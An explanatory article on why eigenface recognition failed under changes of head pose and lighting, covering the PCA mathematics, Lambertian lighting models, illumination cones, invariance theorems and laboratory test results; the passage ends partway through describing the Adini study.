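# Why early face recognition failed under changes of pose and lighting, and what that teaches about testing robustness

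## How eigenface recognition works

A face recognition system matches a new picture of a face to one of the people whose pictures it has stored. The eigenface method, which Turk and Pentland set out in *Eigenfaces for Recognition* (1991), reduces each picture to a short list of numbers and finds the closest stored list. It is called appearance-based because it compares the pixel values of whole face images, whereas other methods compare measured features or fit a three-dimensional model of the head. Researchers used it as their default point of comparison for a decade or two, according to Turk's *Over Twenty Years of Eigenfaces* (2013). The method worked well on frontal faces under steady light, but badly when the head turned or the light moved. The whole procedure takes about a page of linear algebra, so we can trace that failure to particular steps, which is much harder with later, larger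 systems.

In tests of face recognition, the gallery is the set of stored images of known people. A probe is a new image that the system has to match against the gallery, and the identification rate is the share of probes whose closest gallery match shows the right person. Pose is the angle of the head relative to the camera, with 0 degrees for a face looking straight into the lens and 90 for a full profile. Illumination is the direction, number and strength of the lights on the face.

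### Measured features

The first face recognition programs used measurements of the face. Woodrow Bledsoe, Helen Chan and Charles Bisson built such a system between 1964 and 1966 at Panoramic Research in Palo Alto, California. An unnamed intelligence agency paid for the work, and little of it was published. According to a University of Texas memorial reproduced in History of Information's *Woodrow Bledsoe Originates Automated Facial Recognition*, an operator used an electronic tablet to mark points on each photograph, such as the centres of the pupils, the corners of the eyes and the peak of the hairline. The computer used these coordinates to calculate 20 distances, such as the width of the mouth, and compared them with the distances on file. An operator could process about 40 pictures an hour.

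Two photographs rarely show a head at the same angle, so the program first estimated how far the head was tilted and turned, then corrected the distances to what they would be in a frontal view. That correction requires some knowledge of the head's three-dimensional shape. Bledsoe could not measure the actual heads, so he used a standard head derived from measurements of seven heads. Other researchers often matched the raw values of the picture directly, which he described in a 1966 report as "certain to fail in cases where the variability is great". He gave the example of two pictures of the same person with the head at different angles, which correlate very poorly.

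Kanade (1973), in *Picture Processing System by Computer Complex and Recognition of Human Faces*, described a program written at Kyoto University that located the eyes, nose and mouth without a human operator. When one stage gave an unsatisfactory result, the program went back and tried again with other parameters. Kanade ran it on more than 800 photographs. He tested identification with two photographs each of 20 people, and the program matched 15 of the people correctly, an identification rate of 75 per cent. Its measurements worked almost as well as those of a human operator.

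In 1991, measuring facial features was still the most popular approach. Turk and Pentland considered it fragile because the programs often needed a good first guess at where the features were. They also considered it hard to extend to several views of the head, a difficulty that eigenfaces turned out to share. They cited psychological research indicating that individual features and the immediate relations between them do not account for how well adults identify faces.

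### Compressing pictures of faces

The mathematics of eigenface recognition came from Sirovich and Kirby (1987), who were working on a different problem. In *Low-dimensional procedure for the characterization of human faces*, they asked how few numbers are enough to describe a picture of a face. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 16,384 grey values. Most of this information is redundant, because neighbouring pixels on smooth skin have nearly the same value and every frontal face has its eyes, nose and mouth in much the same places.

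They used principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the directions along which a set of data points varies most. *Face Recognition in Subspaces* (Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam, 2011) illustrates the idea with a straight line in three-dimensional space. Each point on the line has three coordinates, but a single number, its position along the line, is enough to identify it. PCA can similarly describe data with fewer numbers when the points don't lie exactly on a line. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variation, the second is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on.

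Sirovich and Kirby, both applied mathematicians at Brown University, asked passing students to sit for a picture and collected 115 of them. They kept the group uniform on purpose: smooth-skinned white men, mostly undergraduates. Each face had to line up with a cross-hair on a monitor, the vertical line running down the middle of the face and the horizontal one through the pupils, and they adjusted the depth until all the faces had the same width. For most of the analysis they cropped the pictures to the eyes and nose. After these preparations roughly 40 numbers per face, each giving the amount of one standard picture to mix in, reproduced a face to within 3 per cent. (Turk and Pentland later gave the figure as about 2 per cent.)

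The students were photographed in the available background light, which changed with the time of day, so Sirovich and Kirby rescaled the brightness of every picture until two small patches high on the cheeks had a standard value. They justified this by treating a picture as the reflectivity of the face at each point multiplied by one overall light level. If the light is uniform, the rescaling removes that level exactly. It cannot remove the effect of a lamp to one side, because the light level then varies across the face.

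Sirovich and Kirby also fitted three people from outside the group. Two were women, and with 40 numbers the errors were 3.9 and 2.4 per cent, remarkably low given that the standard pictures were all of men. For the third person they chose poor light, quite unlike the light in the collection, and the error was 7.8 per cent, twice the higher of the other two. They counted this as a success, and as compression perhaps it was. With only one such face, we can't tell how much of the extra error came from the light and how much from the face itself.

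### From compression to recognition

Turk and Pentland were working on a practical problem. Arbitron, a company that wanted to compete with Nielsen in measuring television audiences, was looking for a set-top box that could detect who was in the room. According to Turk, the box had to tell family members and friends apart, add new viewers easily and ignore the dog on the couch. People watching television mostly face the set, sit fairly still and have little reason to deceive it, and one recognition every two seconds was enough. Turk and Pentland took from Sirovich and Kirby the idea that if a few dozen numbers are enough to rebuild a face, the same numbers might be enough to identify it. Their shorter conference paper, *Face Recognition Using Eigenfaces* (1991), describes the same procedure as their journal article.

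Eigenface recognition begins by treating an image as a vector. An image of N by N pixels has N² brightness values, and writing them one after another gives a vector Γ. These values are also the coordinates of a point in a space of N² dimensions, so an image of 256 by 256 pixels is a point in a space of 65,536 dimensions. Pictures of faces occupy only a small part of this space because their general layout is similar.

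Suppose there are M training images, Γ₁, Γ₂ and so on. Their average is the mean face,

Ψ = (1/M) Σ Γᵢ (summed over all M images),

and what PCA works on is the difference between each image and this average:

Φᵢ = Γᵢ − Ψ.

Now let A be the matrix whose M columns are these difference images. The covariance matrix is

C = AAᵀ,

and each of its entries records how strongly two pixels vary together across the training set. (Strictly there is a factor of 1/M in front, which Turk and Pentland drop. It changes the scale of the result and leaves the directions alone.) The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, that is, the vectors u for which Cu = λu: multiplying them by the matrix changes their length and not their line. The number λ, the eigenvalue, measures how much the training images vary along u. Since each eigenvector has one value per pixel, one can display it as a picture, and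 it looks like "a sort of ghostly face". Hence the name eigenface. An eigenface departs from uniform grey wherever the training faces differ from one another in that direction.

For images of 256 by 256 pixels, C has 65,536 rows and as many columns, over four billion entries in all, and finding its eigenvectors was out of the question at the time. There is a way round this. M images cannot differ from their own average in more than M − 1 independent directions, so all the other eigenvalues are zero and nobody needs the eigenvectors that belong to them. One therefore forms the much smaller matrix

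L = AᵀA,

which has only M rows and M columns, and finds its eigenvectors v, for which

AᵀAv = μv.

Multiplying both sides by A gives

AAᵀ(Av) = μ(Av),

and this is the equation for an eigenvector of C, with Av in the place of u. Each eigenface is thus a weighted sum of the training faces, the weights being the entries of v, and dividing Av by √μ brings it to length one. With 16 training faces of 128 by 128 pixels, the computer solves a 16 by 16 problem in place of a 16,384 by 16,384 one. Sirovich and Kirby had used the same device four years earlier, and a Stanford lecture by Girod (2013), *Eigenimages*, teaches it under their names.

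The method then ranks the eigenfaces by eigenvalue and keeps only the first M′. In many of their trials, Turk and Pentland kept 7 eigenfaces from 16 training faces. They chose the number by rule of thumb from the eigenvalues, reasoning that identifying a face requires fewer components than reproducing it faithfully. Twenty years later, Shakhnarovich and Moghaddam still called the right choice a largely unsolved problem. They suggest looking for a sharp drop in the ranked eigenvalues. The ranking depends only on the amount of variation. Because the calculation contains no information about which images show the same person, a shadow that alters many pixels can appear among the first eigenfaces as easily as a difference between two people.

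The eigenfaces that remain span what Turk and Pentland call face space. To place a new image Γ in it, the computer subtracts the mean face and works out one weight for each eigenface:

ωₖ = uₖᵀ(Γ − Ψ), for k = 1 to M′.

To compute each weight, the system multiplies the difference image by the corresponding eigenface, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. The weights form a vector Ω. With 7 eigenfaces, Ω holds 7 numbers in place of the image's 65,536 pixel values.

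Recognition is then a matter of measuring distances. For each known person k the system stores a vector Ωₖ, the average of the weights from that person's gallery images, of which there may be only one. The distance from the probe to that person is

εₖ = ‖Ω − Ωₖ‖,

the ordinary straight-line distance, and the person with the smallest εₖ is the match, provided that the distance is below a threshold θ. Above the threshold the answer is "unknown". Take an invented case with two eigenfaces. Anna's stored weights are (3, 1), Ben's are (−2, 4), and a probe comes out at (2, 1). Its distance to Anna is 1 and to Ben 5. With a threshold of 2 the system reports Anna. Had the probe landed at (8, 1), Anna would still have been the nearer of the two, but at a distance of 5, and the system would have reported a stranger.

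The eigenfaces are at right angles to one another and have length one, so the distance between two images in face space is the size of their pixel-by-pixel difference after removing the part that lies outside face space. The method is therefore closer to matching raw pictures than the algebra might suggest, and Bledsoe's 1966 warning about such matching applies directly to it.

A further check deals with images that are not faces at all. Because projection throws most of the image away, a picture of almost anything can happen to yield the same few weights as somebody's face. The remedy is to rebuild the image from its weights and to see how much is missing. If Φ = Γ − Ψ is the difference image and Φ′ = Σ ωₖuₖ is its reconstruction, the distance from face space is

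ε = ‖Φ − Φ′‖.

In an illustration by Turk and Pentland, two pictures from the training set had relative distances from face space of 29.8 and 58.5, while a picture of something other than a face had a relative distance of 5,217.4. The system identifies an image as a stored person if it is near both face space and that person. If the image is near face space but far from everyone stored, the system classifies it as an unknown face. It rejects any image far from face space, even when the image's weights resemble a known person's. The system can also locate a face in a larger scene by calculating ε, the distance from face space, at every position and choosing the position where it is lowest.

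### What made it attractive, and what it needs

Speed was a large part of the appeal. Recognising a face took about 0.4 seconds on a Sun workstation, even with a program that Turk and Pentland called rather inefficient. Their live system, with a fixed camera watching part of a room, could recognise up to two or three faces a second. Nobody had to decide beforehand which parts of a face matter or write a routine to find the corner of an eye, because the method computed the eigenfaces from example images. Different examples would produce different eigenfaces. The system could even learn new people without instruction. If several "unknown" images had similar weights, it could infer that they showed one new person and store the average. Turk gives another reason for the method, which is that the neural networks of the late 1980s also learned from examples but their inner workings were hard to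 analyse. He and Pentland wanted a method they could understand and debug, and an eigenface can be viewed as an image.

Eigenface recognition requires a centred, upright face of the same size as those in the training images. A live camera does not supply such images, so Turk and Pentland put a head tracker in front of the recogniser. The tracker detected movement, took a small blob above a larger one to be the head, and used the size of the small blob to rescale the picture. For frontal views, they also tried to estimate any sideways tilt from the symmetry of the face and rotate the image upright. Because PCA does not distinguish a face from its background, they dimmed the edges of the picture. Shifting, rescaling and rotating a flat image cannot turn a profile into a frontal view or change the direction of the light, so for pose and illumination the method depends on stored images that resemble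 the probe.

Turk and Pentland aimed for a model of face recognition that would be "accurate in constrained environments such as an office or a household", and they conceded that it was not an elegant solution to the general problem. They advised collecting several images of each person with some variation in expression and lighting, for instance four images of each of ten people, from which one might keep ten eigenfaces. The introduction to the journal article goes further and suggests that training on a few characteristic views, such as straight on, at 45 degrees and in profile, could allow recognition under "widely varying conditions". The conference paper has "reasonably varying conditions" at the same point. The more modest wording fits what they had built, since both papers later describe the extension beyond frontal views as work in progress.

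What happens outside such limits is now called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a system learned from and those in which people test or use it. In an eigenface system, the training images determine the mean face and the eigenfaces, and the gallery determines the stored weights. If all of those pictures are frontal and were taken in a room with ceiling lights, then a probe taken beside a window, or of someone looking towards the door, is shifted. The computer will still turn it into seven weights and find the nearest person. Whether a probe is shifted depends on the training set as much as on the probe, since a profile view is unfamiliar to a system that has only frontal faces but not to one that has many profiles. According to a volume from the US National Academies, even the simplest appearance-based classifier might perform well with a very large number of gallery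 images of each person, in many poses and under many lights, but a gallery usually holds only a few images per person.

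## Why lighting and head rotation change an image more than identity does

The eigenface method picks the stored person whose picture is nearest to the new one, so it can misidentify someone when differences between pictures of the same person (within-person variation) are larger than differences between pictures of different people (between-person variation). This seems to be usual when lighting and pose change. *Eigenfaces vs. Fisherfaces* (Belhumeur, Hespanha and Kriegman, 1997) quotes the conclusion of Moses and colleagues that the differences light and viewing direction make between images of one face are "almost always larger than image variations due to change in face identity".

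### What principal component analysis keeps

Belhumeur and colleagues use scatter, the sum of squared deviations from a mean, to explain why PCA does not separate the two. The total scatter of the training images is the matrix C from the eigenface calculation,

C = Σ (Γ − Ψ)(Γ − Ψ)ᵀ,

where Γ is an image and Ψ the mean face. Suppose we also know who is in each picture, and let Ψₚ be the mean of the pictures of person p. The deviation of an image from the mean face then splits into two steps, one from the image to its own person's mean and one from there to the mean of everybody:

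Γ − Ψ = (Γ − Ψₚ) + (Ψₚ − Ψ).

If we multiply this out and sum over all images, the cross terms cancel, because the deviations of a person's pictures from their own mean add up to zero. What remains is

C = W + B,

with

W = Σ (Γ − Ψₚ)(Γ − Ψₚ)ᵀ, summed over all images, and

B = Σ Nₚ(Ψₚ − Ψ)(Ψₚ − Ψ)ᵀ, summed over all people,

where Nₚ is the number of pictures of person p. W is the within-person scatter and B the between-person scatter. Along a direction u of length one, the scatter is uᵀCu = uᵀWu + uᵀBu, and the first eigenface is the direction that makes this sum largest. A recogniser needs directions in which the between-person term is large compared with the other (Fisher's criterion, which later methods used, is the ratio of the two). PCA works from the sum alone and keeps whatever varies most, useful or not.

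An example with two pixels, one for the left cheek and one for the right, shows how lighting can change an image more than identity does. Person A gives the values (9, 3) with a lamp on the left and (3, 9) with the lamp on the right. Person B, whose face reflects less light, gives (7, 1) and (1, 7). The scatter of the four images around their mean, (5, 5), is 72 along the direction (1, −1), which measures how much brighter the left cheek is than the right. It is 8 along (1, 1), which measures overall brightness. The first is entirely within-person scatter and the second entirely between-person scatter, so the lighting and identity axes in this example are at right angles.

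With one eigenface, PCA represents each image only by its position along the lighting axis. Both left-lit images get the weight 4.24 and both right-lit images get −4.24, so the weight depends only on the direction of the light and does not distinguish A from B.

The left-lit images differ from each other by (2, 2), which lies along the identity axis, so an eigenface computed from them alone gives each person the same weight under either lamp. The less varied training set therefore produces the better recogniser. Turk and Pentland advised collecting pictures with some variation in lighting, which in this example would make recognition worse unless the system kept a second eigenface. However, the right-lit images lie 8.49 away from the left-trained system's face space, while the training images lie exactly in it, so a strict check on that distance would reject a correctly recognised image as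 not being a face.

It is tempting to conclude that the system should simply keep more eigenfaces. Suppose that the gallery consists of the training images and that the system keeps every component, so that all gallery images lie exactly in face space. By Pythagoras, the squared pixel-by-pixel distance from a probe to a gallery image is then the squared distance within face space plus ε², the squared distance of the probe from face space. Since ε² is the same for every gallery image, leaving it out cannot change which one is nearest. If the images also have a mean of zero and a variance of one, the squared distance between two of them is

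2n(1 − r),

where n is the number of pixels and r is the correlation between the images, so the nearest image is the one that correlates best with the probe. With all its components, as Belhumeur and colleagues point out, the eigenface method is therefore equivalent to plain image correlation. An intermediate number of components may do somewhat better or worse, but adding more only brings the method closer to matching raw pictures.

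In the two-pixel example, the left-lit image of A is 8.49 from the right-lit image of A but only 2.83 from the left-lit image of B. If the gallery holds a left-lit picture of A and a right-lit picture of B, direct comparison will match a right-lit probe of A to B. If all the gallery pictures are left-lit, the same probe is 8.49 from A and 8.94 from B, so it correctly matches A. Images can therefore vary more within a person than between people without causing an error. When the gallery lighting is uniform, the change of light adds about the same distance to every comparison.

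We can work out when this protection fails. Let d be the change that the new light makes to A's picture, and e the difference between A's stored picture and B's. The squared distance from the probe to A is ‖d‖², and to B it is

‖d + e‖² = ‖d‖² + 2d·e + ‖e‖².

The match is correct as long as 2d·e + ‖e‖² is positive. In the example, d and e are perpendicular, so d·e is zero and the match is correct however large d is. With these lengths, however, the match becomes wrong once the angle between d and e exceeds about 99.6 degrees, less than ten degrees past perpendicular. Suppose the lamp on the right is a little weaker and placed slightly differently, so that A's probe is (2, 7). It is 8.06 from A's stored picture and 7.81 from B's, so the system reports B. The larger the change of light is relative to the difference between the people, the less the angle has to exceed 90 degrees to cause an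 error.

In real face images, the effects of lighting and identity are less neatly perpendicular than in the two-pixel faces. Some researchers suggested dropping the first three eigenfaces, assuming that these capture the lighting, and this would work perfectly for the two-pixel faces. Belhumeur and colleagues doubted that the leading components of real face images correspond to lighting alone, so dropping them may also remove information about identity. Lighting and identity are entangled because of how light produces an image.

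### Light on a matte surface

A Lambertian surface is an idealised matte surface, whose brightness depends on the angle of the light and not on the position of the viewer. Paper and plaster come close to it, a mirror does not. At each point,

brightness = albedo × (surface normal · light).

The albedo is the share of light that the surface reflects. The surface normal is an arrow of length one at right angles to the surface, and the light is an arrow pointing towards the lamp, with a length equal to the lamp's strength. The dot product of the two arrows is the lamp's strength multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them. A patch with an albedo of 0.5, lit head-on by a lamp of strength 100, has a brightness of 50. Tilting the patch by 60 degrees reduces its brightness to 25.

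For a whole image, we write the albedo times the normal of each pixel as a row of three numbers and stack the rows into a matrix F, with n rows for n pixels. If s is the light, the image is

x = Fs.

The matrix F describes the face and stays the same as long as the head does not move, and the light s has only three numbers. All the shadowless images of one face in one pose therefore lie in a three-dimensional linear subspace of image space, however many pixels they have. Shashua, in *On Photometric Issues in 3D Visual Recognition From A Single 2D Image*, states the same result in terms of photographs. Given three pictures of a face under lamps whose directions do not all lie in one plane, any other light is a weighted sum of those three lights, and the picture under it is the same weighted sum of the three pictures. The brightness of three suitable points in the new picture is enough to solve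 for the weights.

Belhumeur and colleagues note that, without noise or shadows, a program could store three pictures of each person, measure how far a probe lies from each person's subspace, and make no errors under any lighting. An eigenface system stores a single point for each person instead of the three-dimensional subspace the Lambertian model calls for, and it describes everybody with one common set of eigenfaces although each person has a different F.

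The formula also shows why lighting and identity are not perpendicular in general. If the light changes from s to t, the picture changes by

d = F(t − s),

and the difference from another person, with matrix F′, is

e = (F − F′)s.

The first expression depends on the face, and the second depends on the light. The same lamp changes the image of a flat face and that of a deep-set one in different ways, and a difference in nose shape may be clear under one lamp and faint under another. The angle between d and e need not be near 90 degrees.

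### What shadows add

The formula gives a negative brightness wherever a patch faces away from the lamp. In reality the patch is simply dark. Belhumeur and Kriegman (1996), in *What is the Set of Images of an Object Under All Possible Lighting Conditions?*, therefore write

x = max(Fs, 0),

which replaces each negative value by zero. (Their letter for the matrix is B.) These dark areas are attached shadows, and they break the rule that one can add lights and images freely. Imagine a pixel for which one lamp gives 5 and another, on the far side, gives −3. With both lamps on, the brightness is 5 + 0 = 5. A single lamp whose arrow is the sum of the two arrows gives 5 − 3 = 2. Images with attached shadows thus leave the three-dimensional subspace.

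A face also casts shadows on itself, as when the nose darkens one cheek. Whether a point lies in such a shadow depends on the shape of the rest of the face, so the surface normal at that point is not enough to predict it. Georghiades, Belhumeur and Kriegman note in *From Few to Many* that even on a convex object, some visible points are in shadow unless the light comes from the direction of the camera.

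The variation caused by lighting still has some structure. The image of an object lit by two lamps is the sum of the images lit by each lamp alone, and dimming a lamp scales its image. Any weighted sum of possible images, with weights of zero or more, is therefore another possible image. A set with this property is a convex cone, and Belhumeur and Kriegman call the set of all images of an object in one pose, under all possible lighting, its illumination cone. This holds for objects of any shape or material.

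A convex Lambertian object has a matte surface and no hollows. Each of its surface normals divides the possible light directions into a half that lights the patch and a half that leaves it dark, so an object with m different normals has at most m(m − 1) + 2 shadow patterns, or 999,002 for a thousand normals. Three shadowless pictures taken under independent light directions are still enough to determine the object's illumination cone, which is the set of its images in a fixed pose under all possible lighting. The cone has as many dimensions as the object has different normals, and on a curved surface such as a cheek almost every pixel has its own normal. In principle, then, the images of one motionless face can span about as many dimensions as there are pixels.

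In practice the cone is thin in most of its dimensions. *Analytic PCA Construction for Theoretical Analysis of Lighting Variability in Images of a Lambertian Object* (Ramamoorthi, 2002) reports that the images of a convex Lambertian object, including attached shadows, lie very close to a nine-dimensional subspace. Basri and Jacobs and, independently, Ramamoorthi and Hanrahan had derived this result shortly before. A matte patch collects light from half of all directions at once, which blurs the details of the lighting. Any pattern of light on a sphere can be described as a sum of spherical harmonics, which are standard patterns that run from coarse to fine. The nine coarsest are one uniform pattern, three that are bright on one side and dim on the opposite side, and five at the next level of detail. These nine account for 99 per cent of the energy of the function that turns incoming light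 into the brightness of a matte surface, so finer detail in the lighting has little effect on the image.

Even fewer dimensions capture most of the variation due to lighting when the viewpoint is fixed, because the camera records only the parts of the surface that face it. For a human face, Ramamoorthi calculated that three components account for 91 per cent of this variation and five account for 97 per cent. Earlier experiments by Epstein and colleagues had found 90 and 94 per cent. The agreement is closer than one might have expected, given that the calculation ignores cast shadows and assumes that light is equally likely to come from any direction. Ho and Kriegman, in *On the Effect of Illumination and Face Recognition*, attribute the success of such models to the shape of faces, which are nearly convex. Skin is only approximately Lambertian, since areas such as the forehead can be shiny.

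These figures describe pictures of one person. Five eigenfaces computed from a crowd would not necessarily handle lighting, because each person has a different subspace. The figures also don't measure the share of correct identifications. If lighting outweighed identity by nine to one, as in the two-pixel example, the 3 per cent of lighting variation that five components miss would still equal about a quarter of all the scatter between people.

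### Turning the head

A lamp changes the brightness of each pixel, but the pixel goes on showing the same piece of skin. When the head turns, that piece of skin moves to another pixel. Suppose the camera is far away, X is the distance of a point to the right of the head's vertical axis, and Z is its distance in front of that axis. After the head turns to the right of the picture by an angle θ, the point appears at

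x′ = X cos θ + Z sin θ.

A head might have its nose tip 10 cm in front of the axis it turns on, and its outer eye corners 7 cm in front of that axis and 4.5 cm to either side. Turning it 30 degrees to the right moves the nose tip 5 cm across the picture, the right eye corner 2.9 cm and the left one 4.1 cm. Because the shift depends on depth, sliding or stretching the whole picture can't undo it. A patch on the right side of the head that faced 80 degrees away from the camera now faces 110 degrees away and is out of sight, while skin on the left that the frontal picture didn't show comes into view. If the lamp stays where it is, the shading also changes, because turning the head has the same effect on the light reaching the face as moving the lamp around it in the opposite direction.

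Shashua superimposed the outlines from two pictures of one face, taken before and after a relatively small head rotation. The outlines did not line up, and one could hardly tell from the overlay whether the pictures showed the same person.

Averaging two pictures shows how rotation differs from lighting. The average of a left-lit and a right-lit picture is a picture one could take with both lamps on at half strength. For rotation, consider a row of five pixels across an eye, where the pupil is one dark pixel and the rest are light. The row might be (9, 1, 9, 9, 9) in a frontal view and (9, 9, 9, 1, 9) after a turn. Their average is (9, 5, 9, 5, 9), a double exposure with two grey pupils. The view halfway through the turn has one dark pupil in the middle, (9, 9, 1, 9, 9). The average is 9.8 away from that view, only a little closer than the two originals, which are each 11.3 away. An eigenface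 system has the same limitation because it describes every face as the mean face plus weighted amounts of its eigenfaces. Mixing the two views this way can only fade one out as the other fades in, so it cannot produce the view in between.

Rotation is harder than lighting for PCA to capture, even though it varies in fewer ways. Belhumeur and Kriegman point out that under fixed light, all the poses of a rigid object form a set of at most six dimensions, three for position and three for rotation, whereas the set of possible lighting conditions has infinitely many. But PCA fits flat subspaces. Images under different lighting nearly fit into nine flat dimensions, while the set of poses is curved and does not fit into a small number of them. In the row of five pixels, for example, the pupil's position is a single number, yet the five pictures it can produce are all independent, so no smaller number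 of pictures can be mixed to give all five. The row of pixels exaggerates the effect, because broad features such as the shading of a cheek still overlap with themselves after a small turn, while a pupil does not.

Measurements of position behave much better than pixel values. The formula for x′ is linear in X and Z, and if we average the positions of each point before and after the turn, we get

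½(X + X cos θ + Z sin θ) = cos(θ/2) × [X cos(θ/2) + Z sin(θ/2)].

The expression in square brackets is the position of the point halfway through the turn. For a turn of 30 degrees the factor in front is 0.97, so averaging positions gives an intermediate view that is correct except that it is 3 per cent too narrow. Ullman and Basri built on this kind of regularity. An early paper by Shashua describes their result, which is that one can match a new view of an object to a weighted sum of a few views seen before. The method must first find the same points in each picture. Eigenfaces avoided that search, so it treated a feature that moved as one feature vanishing and another appearing.

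Each pose also has its own range of lighting variation. The three-dimensional subspace, the illumination cone and the nine-dimensional approximation all hold for only one pose, so Georghiades and colleagues built a recogniser that gives each face a separate cone for every pose. Storing pictures of every combination of pose and lighting is impractical. *In Search of Illumination Invariants*, by Chen, Belhumeur and Jacobs, notes that the number of pictures grows exponentially with the number of viewing conditions that can vary. Ten settings for each of the two angles of a lamp and the three angles of a head would require 100,000 pictures per person.

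### Why no measurement is immune to light and pose in general

Moses and Ullman proved in *Limitations of Non Model-Based Recognition Schemes* that, for objects in general, no quantity computed from an image stays the same under every light and from every viewpoint but differs from one object to the next. A recogniser for objects in general therefore cannot use such an invariant to avoid the effects of lighting and viewpoint.

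Their argument begins with viewpoint and treats objects as sets of points in space. Suppose a function f gives the same value for all images of any one object. If two objects can produce an identical image, f must have the same value for both. Any object can be changed into any other with the same number of points by replacing one point at a time. At each step, the objects before and after the change look identical when seen along the line joining the old point to the new one, so f has the same value for both. It therefore has the same value for the first and last objects and cannot distinguish them. Under a mild condition, this remains true even if f may be wrong for up to about 14 per cent of viewing directions. Moses and Ullman extended the result to grey-level images of small matte patches under changes of both viewpoint and light.

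Chen and colleagues found a stronger version for light alone. Moses and Ullman had allowed objects made of disconnected patches floating in space. Chen and colleagues showed that for any two images, even of different things, there is a single smooth Lambertian surface that produces one of them under one lamp and the other under another. The construction is short enough to try on the two-pixel faces. Let I be the brightness of a pixel with a lamp at 45 degrees on the left, and J its brightness with an equal lamp at 45 degrees on the right. If we divide the two Lambertian equations, the albedo cancels and the slope of the surface from left to right is

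(I − J)/(I + J).

The two images of person A give slopes of 0.5 at the left cheek and −0.5 at the right, which describe a symmetrical face that rises towards the nose and falls away again. Pairing the left-lit image of A with the right-lit image of B gives slopes of 0.8 and −0.4, which describe a lopsided but possible surface. So we cannot prove from the images alone that A and B are different people. We doubt that they are the same person because we know faces are roughly symmetrical.

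Ho and Kriegman count unknowns to explain why two images are too few to rule out a common surface. A surface has two unknowns at each pixel, its height and its albedo, and two images give two values at each pixel, so some surface always fits both. Three images give three values at each pixel, and in general no single surface fits them all. Ho and Kriegman add that one surface could account for both a picture of Marilyn Monroe and one of Cary Grant, though it is unlikely to look like a face.

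These limits apply to unconstrained objects, and faces are a narrow class. Adini, Moses and Ullman (1997) state in *Face Recognition* that the limit on illumination invariants need not apply to a system that only has to recognise one class of objects. For viewpoint, Moses and Ullman showed that invariants remain impossible if the class includes all objects close enough to a prototype, and they give faces as an example. But if the objects must also be symmetrical, an invariant exists. When a head turns in front of a distant camera, the distance between the pupils and the distance between the corners of the mouth shrink by the same factor, so their ratio stays constant. Such ratios can separate only people who differ in them, which may not be many.

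Moses and Ullman's theorem rules out any measurement that would make recognition immune to light and pose for all objects without knowledge of those objects. It applies to functions that are the same whatever objects the system has stored. An eigenface system compares each probe with a gallery, so the theorem does not prove that eigenfaces, or face recognition in general, must fail when the light moves. A recogniser does need knowledge of the objects, either from several pictures of each person or from what faces have in common, and a set of frontal pictures under one lamp contains very little of it.

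The theory also doesn't supply an error rate. The scatter values of 72 and 8 are invented, and nobody can derive the figures for real faces, or the angle between a change of light and a change of person, from the Lambertian formula alone. They depend on the shape and skin of the people in the gallery, how similar those people are, and how far the lamp or the head has moved. Measuring how many people a system misidentifies when the lamp moves to one side, or when the head turns by 30 degrees, requires photographs taken with one condition changed at a time.

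## Laboratory tests of lighting and head rotation

Three groups of researchers took such photographs, and their results seem to disagree. Turk and Pentland reported in 1991 that their eigenface system identified 96 per cent of pictures correctly when the lighting varied. In 1997 Adini and colleagues found that a direct comparison of grey levels failed on every face in their collection once the lamp moved from one side to the other. Gross, Shi and Cohn (2001), in *Quo vadis Face Recognition?*, measured 89 per cent accuracy for a PCA system with the room lights on and 61 per cent with them off. The groups also defined a change of head position and an error differently, which accounts for much of the disagreement.

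### Sixteen people under three lights

Turk and Pentland photographed 16 people in every combination of three lightings, three head orientations and three head sizes, for 27 pictures of each person and 432 in all. They stored each picture at six resolutions, so they report over 2,500 images. The light came from straight ahead, 45 degrees and 90 degrees, according to Gross (2005) in *Face Databases*.

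For each trial, Turk and Pentland trained the system on 16 of these pictures, one per person and all taken under the same conditions. They computed seven eigenfaces, and the system then assigned every picture in the database to one of the 16 people. It had no distance threshold, so it could not label a picture "unknown". Random guesses would have been right about 6 per cent of the time. In a second experiment, they restored the threshold. They tightened it until the system made no errors, and also tried a setting at which it rejected a fifth of the pictures.

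| What varied | Correct, with no rejections | Rejected as unknown to reach 100% correct | Correct, with 20% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 96% | 19% | 100% |
| Head orientation | 85% | 39% | 94% |
| Head size | 64% | 60% | 74% |

Turk and Pentland concluded that changes of lighting cause relatively few errors. They reasoned that neighbouring pixels stay highly correlated when only the light changes, whereas a change of size destroys most of the correlation between one image and another. The argument about size is convincing, since enlarging a face puts the eyes and mouth on different pixels. The argument about lighting is weaker, because neighbouring pixels correlate in any smooth picture, including pictures of two different people. Their correlation therefore does not show that two pictures of one face under different lighting resemble each other.

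The lighting result is weaker once rejections are counted. Without a threshold, the system misidentified only 4 per cent of the pictures. To eliminate those errors it had to reject 19 per cent, so at least 15 of every 19 rejected pictures were ones it had matched to the right person. Under a new light, the right person was usually still the closest match, but often no closer than a wrong match might be. That is acceptable for a set-top box that chooses among four family members, but not for a door lock, because a threshold strict enough to keep strangers out would also turn away many of the people it should admit.

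According to Gross, the 85 per cent for head orientation covers three positions: upright, tilted to the right and tilted to the left. A program can correct a tilt by rotating the picture, but it cannot correct a turn to the side this way. Turk and Pentland's experiment therefore has no figure for this second change of pose, which hides one cheek and reveals the other.

Two details of the procedure probably raised all three averages. The system recognised its own training pictures perfectly, and the graphs of the results include them. If the averages also include them, the rates on new conditions alone were about 94, 78 and 46 per cent. The pictures also contained a lot of background, which the system used along with the face. If each person sat for all 27 pictures in one session, hair and clothing may have helped it too.

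### Twenty-five men and 107 ways of processing a picture

Many face recognition programs of the 1990s processed pictures before comparing them, to try to remove the effect of lighting. Adini and colleagues tested whether any of the usual methods did this. They chose 25 men without glasses, beards or moustaches, and before each photograph they lined up the man's eye corners, the bottom of his nose and the middle of his face with reference marks. They photographed each man with a lamp on the left and then with a lamp on the right. To change the viewpoint, a robot arm moved the camera 34 degrees to the side while the head and lamp stayed still, so the light on the face did not change.

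Adini and colleagues compared the distance between two pictures of the same man, such as one lit from the left and one from the right, with the distances from one of those pictures to pictures of the other 24 men under the same lamp. They counted his face as missed if any other man's picture was closer than his own second picture. They also recorded how many of the other men were closer, to find out whether a miss came from a single lookalike. The study does not report identification rates.

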